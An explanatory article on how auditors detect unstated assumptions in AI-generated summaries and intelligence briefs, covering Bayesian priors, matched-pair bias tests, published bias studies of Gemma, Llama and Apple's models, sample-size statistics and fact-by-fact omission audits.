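# Auditing AI summaries and briefs for hidden priors

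## What is a hidden prior, and why does a single summary not show it?

A hidden prior is an assumption about what is likely or important that an AI system brings to a source and does not state in its output. A language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more of it) has to choose what to keep when it summarizes a source, and has to start from some idea of how often an event happens when it estimates the event's probability. It rarely states these starting points. Checking that a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports every statement in it, does not reveal them, so a faithful summary can still mislead. Auditors who look for hidden priors try to find out what a system assumed and whether it had grounds to.

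### Summaries and briefs in use

Many people now read AI summaries they didn't ask for. Apple Intelligence condenses notifications, text messages and emails on hundreds of millions of iPhones, iPads and Macs, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Google shows short generated answers, called AI Overviews, in its search results. A Google vice president said they reached more than 2 billion people a month in March 2026 (Akintaro, *Google says AI Overviews has hit 2 billion users globally*, 2026), and Google's figure for June was above 2.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). In long-term care, language models write and summarise case notes to cut paperwork (Rickman, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, 2025).

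A brief is a summary for someone who has a decision to make, and it also includes rankings, judgments or probabilities. In *AI and Expertise*, the pseudonymous counterintelligence analyst William Martin describes intelligence work as decision-makers delegating the gathering and interpretation of information to a service, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. So the reader of a brief, almost by definition, will not go through the sources and depends on the judgment of whoever did.

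AI has begun to produce briefs too. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much the software did alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement and qualifies only the claim that it was the first of its kind anywhere. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that AI generated a report some time in the previous year. The stronger version may well be right, but Defense One's account of the speech does not include it.

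Ellis's plans matter more here than the one report. According to Semafor, he expects AI "coworkers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would help draft key judgments, the sentences where a prior shapes the conclusion, and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, while humans would still make the important decisions.

### A belief about what is likely

A hidden prior takes two forms, and one of them has an exact arithmetic. Suppose a system reads a report and has to say how likely an attack is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a multiplication:

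odds after the report = odds before the report × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the ratio of how probable the report would be if an attack were coming to how probable it would be if none were. If the report describes troop movements that are three times as common before attacks as at other times, the ratio is 3 to 1.

Two systems read the same report, and both treat it as multiplying the odds of an attack by 3. One starts from a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and reaches odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. The other starts from 30%, or 3 to 7, and reaches 9 to 7, which is 56%. Their briefs give these different probabilities even though both cite the report faithfully.

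Those two numbers call for different words in US intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees all the US spy agencies, sets their vocabulary for likelihood in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The table lists the directive's seven terms with their probability ranges. The last column gives the priors that would lead a system to each term after reading this one report, found by working Bayes' rule backwards.

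| Term in Directive 203 | Probability | Prior that leads there after 3-to-1 evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost no chance | 1–5% | 0.3–1.7% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | 1.7–7.7% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 7.7–21% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | 21–29% |
| likely | 55–80% | 29–57% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 57–86% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | 86–97% |

So the first brief calls the attack "unlikely" and the second calls it "likely". The second brief's 56% is only about a point above the floor of the "likely" band, and a prior of 28% instead of 30% would have changed the word to "roughly even chance". More generally, the last column shows that a report of this strength can lead to any term on the scale, depending on the prior.

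The same point is easier to see in log-odds. The log-odds of p are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and on this scale we add the logarithm of the evidence ratio to the prior's log-odds instead of multiplying. The report adds 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) to both systems, so they remain 1.35 apart. In percentages the gap grows from 20 points to 31, even though both systems learned the same thing. The 1.35 difference between the priors is also larger than the 1.10 shift from the whole report, which both briefs cite.

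In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described the human version of this job. He held that analysts asked about a possible Soviet attack had to decide how likely it was, then find language that would convey exactly that judgment to the reader. A hidden prior affects the judgment itself, before the analyst reaches the choice of language that Directive 203 governs.

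(Nor do analysts always use the scale. One practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that a tiny percentage of them applied the directive's framework, and that analysts mostly write "likely" and "unlikely" without its percentages. An auditor who converts the words in an old brief into numbers should expect some slack.)

### A weighting of what matters

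The other form of hidden prior is a ranking of what is worth a reader's time, rather than a probability. Suppose the same report mentions the troop movements, a cancellation of army leave and, further down, a fresh round of talks between the two governments. One summary opens with the troops and gives the talks half a sentence, while another opens with the talks and omits the cancelled leave. The source supports every statement in both, but their readers come away with different impressions because the two systems ranked the facts differently.

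A weighting is harder to audit than a belief, because events can eventually show that 30% was too high but can't show that the talks deserved the first sentence. To judge that, an auditor needs some account of what this reader needed to know, and people can disagree about it in good faith. The two forms also reinforce each other. A system that assigns a low probability to attacks has a reason to treat the cancelled leave as clutter, and if it drops the detail, the reader loses evidence that might have led him to raise the low estimate.

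### One output, two unknowns

An auditor who has only the second brief, which puts the attack at 56%, can't work out the system's prior. The system could have started at 30% and treated the report as evidence of 3 to 1, started at 10% and treated it as much stronger evidence, at nearly 12 to 1, or started at 50% and treated it as very weak evidence, at 9 to 7. All three give 56%, because the result depends on the prior and the evidence ratio together. Having the source helps less than she might hope, since it doesn't state an evidence ratio.

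Her task is harder when the output contains no number. A summary that omits the talks may reflect a standing tendency to play down diplomacy, a word limit, or one unlucky run, and all three would produce the same text.

Bias is a pattern in how a system turns sources into outputs, so a single summary isn't enough to show it. An auditor also needs to know what the system would have written from a different source or on another run, or how its outputs compare with the world over many cases. She can find out by varying the source, running the system again on the same source, or waiting to compare its outputs with what happens.

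Varying the source means changing a detail that should make no difference and watching the output, as Rickman did when he swapped the gender in the care records of 617 people. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* argues that any difference between the two summaries in this design could only reflect the patient's apparent sex, because the medical content had not changed. That is slightly too strong for any one pair, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two summaries of an identical record can also differ. Separating the effect of the detail from this noise takes many records or many runs. For the same reason, the non-profit AI Forensics, in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), needed 200 generated news stories to show that Apple's summaries mention ethnicity more often for some groups than for others, which a single summary mentioning someone's ethnicity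 could not show.

Varying the source does not reveal a prior that is the same in every case. A system that starts every case from 30% will pass a test that swaps one country's name for another, even if the right figure is 10%. Asking the system the same question repeatedly will show that its answers centre on 56%, but not whether that figure is right. Only a record of what happened can test that directly, and building one takes time and many forecasts. None of these procedures shows where the prior comes from. In a live product, it may be in the model, the developer's instructions or the step that selects the sources.

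### What a hidden prior is not

Several other faults, and one virtue, can look like a hidden prior from a distance.

Fabrication is the easiest problem to tell apart from a hidden prior. In the spring of 2026, during the war in Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command fed intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which tied the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's reporting, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. A prior may have contributed (a system predisposed to identify weapons parts may do so from an ambiguous manifest), but officials didn't need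 to know that to catch the error, because the report contained a false statement. The two attack briefs contain no such statement. Neither 25% nor 56% appears in the source, but a strict checker could object to both figures equally, so the objection gives no reason to prefer either brief.

Random variation is a separate fault from a hidden prior. If a system gives 25% on one run and 40% on the next from the same report, its user has a reliability problem, possibly a serious one. The prior shows in the level around which the estimates scatter across repeated runs.

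An opinion that the brief states openly is not hidden, even if it is wrong. Under ODNI's Directive 203, analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information, and should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption fails. In the attack example the prior is a linchpin, since it alone separates "unlikely" from "likely", so leaving it unstated falls short of the standard. To meet the standard, the brief would need one more sentence saying that the chance stood at 30% before this report came in and that a starting point of 10% would have brought the judgment down to "unlikely". A reader who thinks 30% is too high could then redo the calculation. The rule depends on the author knowing which assumptions went into the judgment, which is a lot to expect of a language model and of some analysts.

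A hidden prior can be sound if it matches the base rate, which is how often an event happens in the relevant class of cases. If attacks have followed one in ten comparable build-ups, then a system with a prior of 10% began in the right place, and the report supports an estimate of 25%. The brief would be better if it stated the 10%, but an auditor who pushed the estimate towards 50% for balance would make it worse. Analysts can disagree about which build-ups are comparable. They can defend using build-ups along any border or only those by this particular government, and the two classes have different rates of attack. Two competent people can therefore hold different priors without either being biased.

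### Wrong, or unwarranted

A system needs a prior to turn evidence of 3 to 1 into a probability. A prior of 50% is no more neutral than any other, and it would turn the same report into a 75% chance of attack, higher than the figure in either brief. A system could instead report only that the evidence favours an attack 3 to 1 and let readers apply their own priors. That is honest, but it gives decision-makers less than they asked for, and the 3 to 1 figure is itself a judgment. Summarising also requires choosing how much weight to give each point, so only the uncut source is free of the summariser's emphasis.

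An auditor therefore learns nothing by finding that a system has a prior. She can more usefully ask whether the prior is wrong or unwarranted, since it can be one without the other. A prior is wrong when it doesn't match the world, as when the system starts from 30% and the base rate is 10%. It is unwarranted when the system shouldn't have relied on it for this source and this reader, however accurate it is on average. For example, a model might soften a woman's fracture risk into a remark about anxiety. Even if anxiety were more common among women in care, her record already contains the facts about her, and a general expectation shouldn't override them. Outcomes can reveal a wrong prior, but to show that a prior is unwarranted, the auditor has to argue which details should count. She has to do this before she runs the test, when she chooses which detail to change.

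### The gap in current tradecraft

Intelligence services have thought about unstated assumptions for longer than most institutions. In "The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI", a research note published in June 2026 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that current policy and tradecraft frameworks are not equipped to validate a machine's judgment or audit AI's influence on analysis. Experts in CNN's report on the ship incident, as relayed by Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, make a related point about accuracy, noting that the United States has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce.

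Pfaff's reasoning closely fits the distinction between faithfulness and priors, though she does not use those terms. She argues that generative AI influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider before they reach a conclusion, and that the finished product becomes a synthesis of the arguments the AI treats as most crucial. An analyst under time pressure may accept that weighting of what matters uncritically. She also expects AI to pull analysts towards the most common interpretation, at the expense of dissent. The note is an argument, not an experiment, and its views are Pfaff's own, not the US government's. It establishes that a specialist inside the system sees no working method, but it does not measure how often AI has tilted a judgment.

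Her remedies would only partly address hidden priors. She wants analysts to mark which contributions came from AI and to describe the prompts they used, which would show readers where a prior might have entered but not what it is. She also recommends using several models alongside human judgment. This helps if the models have different priors, but models that share a prior will agree with each other, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Finally, she proposes audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews of cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes or inaccurate threat assessments. Logs would give an auditor the many outputs needed to look for a prior. But reviews that start from known mistakes would miss most of the relevant cases. For example, they would never include a brief that called an attack "unlikely" when none came, whatever prior had produced that word.

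## Does the summary change when one irrelevant detail is changed?

A matched pair is two versions of one source that differ in a single detail that should not affect the summary. If a system's summaries of the two versions differ by more than its run-to-run variation, the detail caused the difference, and the auditor has found an assumption the system attaches to it. Almost anyone who can use a product can run this test, because it needs only black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs).

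### The procedure

The auditor first chooses a detail, such as a person's gender or ethnicity, and should be able to say why it is irrelevant to the summary's reader. She then writes two versions of each source, differing only in that detail and whatever has to change with it, such as pronouns and titles.

The system then summarises every version several times, because each summary is only one draw from the distribution of summaries it might produce. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of how language models summarise life narratives, describes summaries this way.

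Next the auditor gives each summary a numerical score. This can be 1 if the summary keeps a certain fact and 0 if it doesn't, a count of health terms, or a rating of tone. A language model can rate the tone, though it may have biases of its own. For a brief, the score can be the stated probability.

The last step is to subtract one rate from the other. Suppose seven of ten summaries keep a man's ethnicity when the story says he is Black, and five of ten keep it when the same story says he is White. The difference for that story is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The auditor calculates this difference for every story and averages the results. A gap of 7 to 5 in one story could easily be chance, but chance differences tend to cancel out over hundreds of stories.

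Repeated runs also show how much summaries of the same input differ. Without that baseline, an auditor can mistake noise for an effect. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues ran every résumé twice under the same name, and counted a difference between names only where it exceeded the difference between those reruns. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swapped details in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. With 100 profiles, random variation alone produced an average effect size of about 0.09 standard deviations, because the measure ignores direction and so positive and negative differences can't cancel out.

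### Why the auditor has to write the versions

Steen and Markert (2023) showed in *Bias in News Summarization* that counting how often ordinary summaries mention men and women can be very misleading, although it takes less work than changing one detail and comparing the summaries. In two standard collections of news articles, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male. The articles with more male words were also much more likely to be about sport, and those with more female words about family.

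They then built four toy summarisers with known biases. One took three random sentences, and another took the first three. A topic-based summariser took more sentences from sport articles than from family articles and ignored gender. A sexist summariser picked the sentences with the most male words from sport articles and the most female words from family articles. On a common score that measures bias as departure from equal mention of men and women, the sexist summariser looked the least biased of the four. In one collection it scored 0.02, against 0.15 for random selection. After the score was adjusted for the share of men and women in the sources, the random summariser no longer looked biased, but the topic-based one still looked worse than the sexist one, at 0.14 against 0.10.

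To control the sources, Steen and Markert took 683 newswire articles and made 20 versions of each with different assignments of male and female first names, pronouns and titles. Across seven summarisers, all now several generations old, a person's gender made almost no difference to whether the summary mentioned them. But the models showed bias when they invented people. Between 81% and 94% of the invented people whose gender the researchers could classify were men.

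A result of "almost no difference" is informative only if the test would have detected a real difference. To check this, the researchers added an instruction for one model to focus on the women in the text. Its bias score for including people rose from 0.04 to 0.71, so the method can detect this kind of bias.

### Care records with the gender swapped

Rickman applied the same idea to real documents that affect what help people get. He used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, from one London local authority between 2010 and 2020. He removed descriptions where changing the person's gender would make the situation no longer comparable, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. He then used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each remaining text for the other gender. He kept only the pairs whose versions matched in number of sentences and words per sentence, ignoring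 gendered words such as "man" and "woman", which left 617 pairs.

Four models summarised the texts: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. Each model used six length settings, five with a cap and one without. This produced 617 × 2 × 6 × 4 = 29,616 summaries, which form 14,808 pairs, or 3,702 for each model. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), describes 29,616 pairs, which is double the real number.

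Gemma's summaries differed clearly between men and women, even though the records were identical apart from gender. The table lists some of the counts from Rickman's study.

| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 |
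| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The average gap in physical health terms is small, about one extra word in every five or six summaries of men, but the individual pairs are more worrying. In one, the man's summary mentions a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's refers to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". In another, the man's summary lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentions "health complications". The large gap in the word "text" arises because Gemma more often opened a woman's summary by describing the document and a man's by describing him. Where the length was capped, opening with the document used up words that could have gone to the woman's diagnoses.

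Rickman measured tone with two automatic sentiment scorers and dropped a third because it rated the male and female versions of the original records differently, before any model had summarised them. Both remaining scorers rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. This is a disadvantage for women, because a summary that leaves out illnesses sounds more positive and care depends on need. The two scorers hardly correlated with each other (0.09), so the word counts are better evidence than either.

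A faithfulness check would detect almost none of this. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the source, and found 18 invented diagnoses in nearly 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's differences came mainly from omissions.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in themes or in any single word. It used 13,696 physical health terms for women and 13,618 for men. The same procedure had detected Gemma's differences, so Llama 3's result does not just reflect an insensitive test. Llama 3 had also rewritten the records, so it was summarising text it had partly produced. It isn't obvious that this would hide a bias, but a repeat with a different rewriter would settle whether it did. Rickman's working paper reports a repeat on about 400 synthetic case notes, with the same pattern for both models.

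These results apply to two models that Rickman ran himself. According to LSE, over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models they use.

### Apple's summaries and ethnicity

AI Forensics tested an Apple model that was already on people's phones, using the framework Apple offers to outside developers. According to The Decoder, the researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories, each in four versions, with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist. The model summarised each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries, 2,000 per group. The summaries kept the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time for White protagonists, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian protagonists.

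Every version stated the ethnicity, so a summary could keep or drop it and still be faithful. The gap therefore shows that the model more often treated "White" as a detail it could leave out. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* interprets the result as the model assuming that people are White, but dropping the word doesn't establish that. The test also doesn't show how often summaries should mention ethnicity, since a summariser would pass whether it always kept it or always dropped it.

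Apple has since introduced a third generation of its foundation models, so these figures describe an earlier system.

### Sources that leave a question open

AI Forensics also ran a more sensitive test, using more than 70,000 short scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different professions. A faithful summary should leave the pronoun ambiguous. Instead, 77% of the summaries tied it to one of the two people, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. So about 52% of all the summaries made a stereotyped choice, 25% made the opposite choice and 23% left the pronoun ambiguous.

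Bayes' rule explains why this works so well. An ambiguous sentence favours neither reading, so its evidence ratio is 1 to 1 and the odds after reading it equal the odds before. A system that still picks one reading has to rely on its prior, whereas the facts in an ordinary source can outweigh the prior.

The choices closely followed the actual share of women in each US profession, according to The Decoder. So the prior may have been roughly accurate about the workforce, but using it was still unwarranted, because the model stated something about a particular person that the source did not.

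A smaller set of 900 scenarios covered other characteristics, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. Apple's model invented a connection in 15% of cases, and 72% of those followed a stereotype. In one example, the text didn't specify which of two clients had tested positive, and the summary assigned the result to the gay client. Google's much smaller Gemma3-1B invented a connection in only 6% of cases, and 59% of those followed a stereotype. If each scenario produced one summary, that 59% is based on about 54 cases and could easily occur by chance if the true rate were 50%, so the lower rate of invention is the firmer finding.

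AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are synthetic and that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns, which AppleInsider considers the biggest flaw in the research. This is a fair objection to using 77% as an estimate of how often phones mislead people, but a weaker one to the probe itself, which measures what the model does when the text is ambiguous. To estimate the rate in daily use, an auditor would need to count how often real messages contain such ambiguity.

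### How many summaries are enough?

The gap between 53% and 64% looks convincing with 2,000 summaries per group. The usual check divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

standard error = √(0.53 × 0.47/2,000 + 0.64 × 0.36/2,000) = 0.0155

z = 0.11/0.0155 = 7.1

Chance would produce a z beyond 2 in either direction only about one time in twenty, and a z of 7 practically never. But this calculation treats the 2,000 summaries as independent. They aren't, because they come from only 200 stories, and the ten summaries of one story will tend to agree. For example, if ethnicity is central to a story, all ten may keep it.

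Summaries of the same story are correlated, so statisticians correct for this clustering by using a smaller effective sample size. With m summaries per story and a correlation of r between them, the effective size is the total number of summaries divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 10 summaries per story and an assumed r of 0.6, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so 2,000 summaries are equivalent to about 312 independent ones.

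| Correlation between summaries of one story | Effective number per group | Standard error of the gap | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.5 points | 7.1 |
| 0.6 (assumed) | 312 | 3.9 points | 2.8 |
| 1 | 200 | 4.9 points | 2.2 |

Even in the worst case, where all ten summaries of a story agree, the test statistic for the gap stays just above the conventional threshold of 1.96. The gap is statistically significant under all of these assumptions, but far less certain than a statistic of 7.1 would suggest.

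The table also doesn't account for the use of the same 200 stories in every group, which works in the auditor's favour. A story that makes ethnicity prominent raises the rate in both versions, and subtracting within each story removes that shared influence. If the two versions' rates correlated at 0.5 across stories, also an assumed value, the standard error would fall to 2.8 points and z would rise to about 4. The safest analysis is to calculate one difference per story and treat those 200 differences as the data, which handles both problems.

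Running each story more times soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.6, running each of 200 stories once is equivalent to having 200 independent summaries, running each ten times is equivalent to 312, and running each a thousand times is equivalent to only 333. Adding new stories helps much more. Under the assumptions behind the z of 2.8, 200 stories give about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 11 points. The auditor would need roughly 2,700 stories to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 3 points.

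Clustering also makes a large difference in practice. Steen and Markert calculated margins of error both by resampling the name assignments and by resampling whole articles. For one model's tendency to invent men, the first method gave a range of 0.35 to 0.40 and the second a range of 0.14 to 0.50. Similar caution applies to Rickman's theme counts, because his test on the totals treats every word as a separate observation. His findings about single words are more reliable, because each word also had to pass a regression that accounted for the document.

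### Testing many details

An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant details at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm, and has a 64% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025 for 20 details.

A gap as large as the one between Black and White protagonists (z = 2.8) would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.005. That is significant if the auditor planned three comparisons with the White versions, where the threshold is 0.017, but not if she tried 20 details and reported the most striking one. The Hispanic and Asian gaps, with z values of around 10 on the same assumptions, would be significant in either case. An auditor should therefore write down her comparisons before she runs them.

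With thousands of words, the Bonferroni correction would discard many real differences. Rickman used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the results from the smallest probability to the largest and gives each rank its own threshold. Among his 16 comparisons of themes, T5's greater use of subjective language for men had a probability of 0.035, low enough to count as a finding on its own. It ranked fifth, where the threshold is 5/16 × 0.05 = 0.016, so it didn't count.

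Corrections can also hide real effects. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that is not statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one summary that calls a woman's decisions unwise, when a man's would not have been called that, could affect how a care professional treats her.

Strict tests have failed to find some expected effects. Vohra and Ravikiran registered their plans in advance and varied only the applicant's name in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as changing the names did, so an auditor should try more than one scoring method before attributing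 a difference to the detail.

In very large samples, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Nghiem and colleagues generated nearly a million résumé summaries from four models, varying only the name. Average length differed significantly between groups in every model, but never by more than 0.71 of a word or punctuation mark. The factual sentences stayed largely stable. The sentence assessing the candidate's fit varied more, mostly in a small number of extreme cases and without consistently favouring any group. Averages would hide these cases, so an auditor should also check the largest differences between pairs of summaries.

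### Finding details nobody suspected

A matched pair can reveal only the effect of the detail the auditor thought to change. For example, an auditor who tests only gender and ethnicity will not learn whether the model also reacts to how formally someone writes.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for details that might influence a model's decisions. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes details to test. The system then writes versions with and without each detail. Among the pairs whose two versions get different decisions, it tests whether the decisions flip more often in one direction, as McNemar's test does, and applies a Bonferroni correction. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, it found known biases about gender and race, along with effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and writing formality that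 earlier manual work had missed. The effects were often small. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion.

The study tested yes-or-no decisions. An auditor could adapt the method to summaries by replacing "approve" and "reject" with "keeps the fact" and "drops the fact", though she would have to choose which facts to check. The search also tests only the details that the proposing model suggests.

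Another approach is to test a very large number of names. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into template sentences. They wrote each sentence so that its text alone determined the right label. For example, in a sentence where a country's funding claims collapse when partners ask for verification, the right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The audit covered 16 models, three languages and 12 tasks, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

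The score compares each country's result with those of all the other countries when put in the same sentence. If countries average 0.3 on a sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a country with a result of 0.2 gets a score of −1. Sweden averaged +0.62 across sentences and tasks, and North Korea averaged −1.26. Israel scored above average on three tasks but well below average on breaches of international law, so a single score per country can hide opposite results on different tasks.

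Because the scores are relative, a bias that affects every country equally disappears when the average is subtracted. A large score can also come from a small change in the model's answers if all the names get nearly the same answer. The framework covers only classification by models with openly available weights, so it doesn't show that these preferences also appear in summaries. For an auditor of intelligence briefs, its results are most useful as a list of countries to test first.

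### Unnatural versions

Swapping words can produce text that nobody would write. "Her" may need to become "him" or "his", and a program that swaps "black" and "white" must not change "Black Friday" or "the White House", as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes. A language model handles such cases better but may make other changes, so Rickman checked his pairs sentence by sentence.

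Names also make testing difficult because they carry several signals. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, separates these signals. One test changes only the gender, so a 59-year-old woman called Keisha becomes a man called Keisha. Another replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, a name associated with the same gender and racial group. The second test is a useful control because if it changes the output as much as the gender change does, the model may be reacting to the particular name.

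There is some evidence that artificial text doesn't ruin these tests. Steen and Markert found only minor differences in summary quality between original and altered articles. Elbouanani and colleagues compared their invented sentences with real text, and the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 for one large Llama model. Altered text is a bigger problem when the source describes famous events. When Steen and Markert replaced a public figure's name, some of the models they tested restored the original from memory. An auditor who swaps the countries in a report on a real war could run into the same problem, so invented events would be safer.

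### Details that do matter

Some details affect what a good summary should contain. *EQUITRIAGE* excludes pregnancy and conditions such as prostate complaints from its swaps, as Rickman excluded domestic violence. These exclusions make the pairs fair, but they remove cases in which assumptions about gender could do the most harm. Rickman accepts that his method can't show how models treat those cases.

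The problem is harder for briefs. Suppose an auditor changes the country in a report of troop movements and the estimated chance of an attack rises from 25% to 40%. If one government has attacked after such movements far more often than the other, the estimate should change. Elbouanani and colleagues concede that their own scores may partly reflect knowledge about the world. They limit the problem by using sentences that already settle the answer, but a report about a possible attack can't settle whether it will happen. The auditor can still use a matched pair to measure how much the country's name changes the system's estimate, which here is a doubling of the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. She needs the two countries' base rates to decide whether that is too much.

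## Can an auditor tell what was left out or played down?

An auditor can measure what a system leaves out if she starts from the source instead of the summary. She lists the facts in the source, finds out which of them people consider important, and checks which ones the summaries keep. If facts of one kind go missing more often than equally important facts of another kind, she has evidence of a hidden prior about what matters. She can use documents as they are, whereas a matched pair requires altering them. But the result depends on who judges which facts are important.

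### Why faithfulness checks miss omissions

A faithfulness check tests only the statements in a summary, so it can't detect facts that the summary left out. For example, a summary of the report on troop movements, cancelled army leave and fresh talks between two governments would get a perfect score if it read only "The report concerns two neighbouring countries."

To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the source and check whether each fact appears in the summary. Every summary leaves some facts out, so a missing fact isn't necessarily a fault. The auditor also needs a way to decide which facts should have been included.

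### No single right selection

Competent people who summarise the same text choose different facts. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau, 2004) introduces the Pyramid method, which accounts for this variation. Several people summarise one source, and annotators break their summaries into short units of content. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that the same number of units could reach.

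Suppose five people summarise the troop report. All five mention the troop movements, four mention the cancelled leave, three the talks, three the closure of an airfield and one the weather. The best possible total for three facts is 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. A summary with the troops, the leave and the talks scores 12/12, but so does one that mentions the airfield instead of the talks. A summary with the troops, the leave and the weather scores 10/12, or 0.83.

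The method is good for spotting a poor choice in one summary, but it can miss a preference that recurs across many. A system that chose the airfield over the talks in 90 of 100 such reports would get full marks every time. The weights also depend on who wrote the five summaries. Five military analysts and five diplomats would probably produce different pyramids from the same report, and neither would be neutral.

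### A fact-by-fact audit

To find a standing preference, the auditor pools facts from many sources and tests what predicts whether the summaries keep a fact. She splits each source into short statements that can be true or false on their own. Several people then rate how important each fact is to a particular reader making a particular decision, before they see any summary that could influence their ratings. The system summarises each source several times, and the auditor marks every fact as kept or dropped. To measure playing down as well, she can add a middle mark for facts mentioned only vaguely.

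She then fits a logistic regression, a standard method for explaining a yes-or-no result, to all the facts together:

log-odds that a summary keeps a fact = a + b × importance + c × position + d × length + e × feature

The feature is whatever the auditor suspects the system of favouring or neglecting, such as whether a fact concerns diplomacy. Its coefficient, e, is her estimate of the selection prior, which is how much the feature changes a fact's chance of being kept when importance, position and length are equal.

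Each of the other terms accounts for an innocent reason a fact might be left out. News reports put important facts first, and summarisers often favour openings, so a fact near the end may be dropped because of its position. Longer facts use up more of the word limit, and shorter summaries hold fewer facts of every kind. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests whether the notes that chatbots store about their users' preferences remove critical information or just shorten the answer. Its model similarly compares answers at the same length and within the same scenario.

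### An invented example

Suppose an auditor takes 40 reports, each with five military facts and five diplomatic ones. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that raters call each fact either important or minor, and that the military and diplomatic facts match in position and length. All the numbers are made up.

| Facts | Military: kept | Diplomatic: kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| important | 96 of 120 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
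| minor | 32 of 80 (40%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| all | 128 of 200 (64%) | 64 of 200 (32%) |

The summaries keep military facts twice as often, but this overstates the preference, because the raters considered more of the military facts important. Among equally important facts the gap is 20 points instead of 32. In odds, an important military fact has 4 to 1 in favour of survival and an important diplomatic one 1.5 to 1. For minor facts the odds are 0.67 to 1 and 0.25 to 1. The ratio is 2.67 both times, and its natural logarithm is 0.98, so the regression gives:

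log-odds of being kept = −0.41 + 1.79 × important − 0.98 × diplomatic

The penalty for being about diplomacy is a little over half the reward for being important. An auditor who treats the 400 facts as independent gets a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 4.2 for the odds ratio. But facts from one report tend to be kept or left out together, so the interval should be wider, for the same reason as with repeated summaries of one story.

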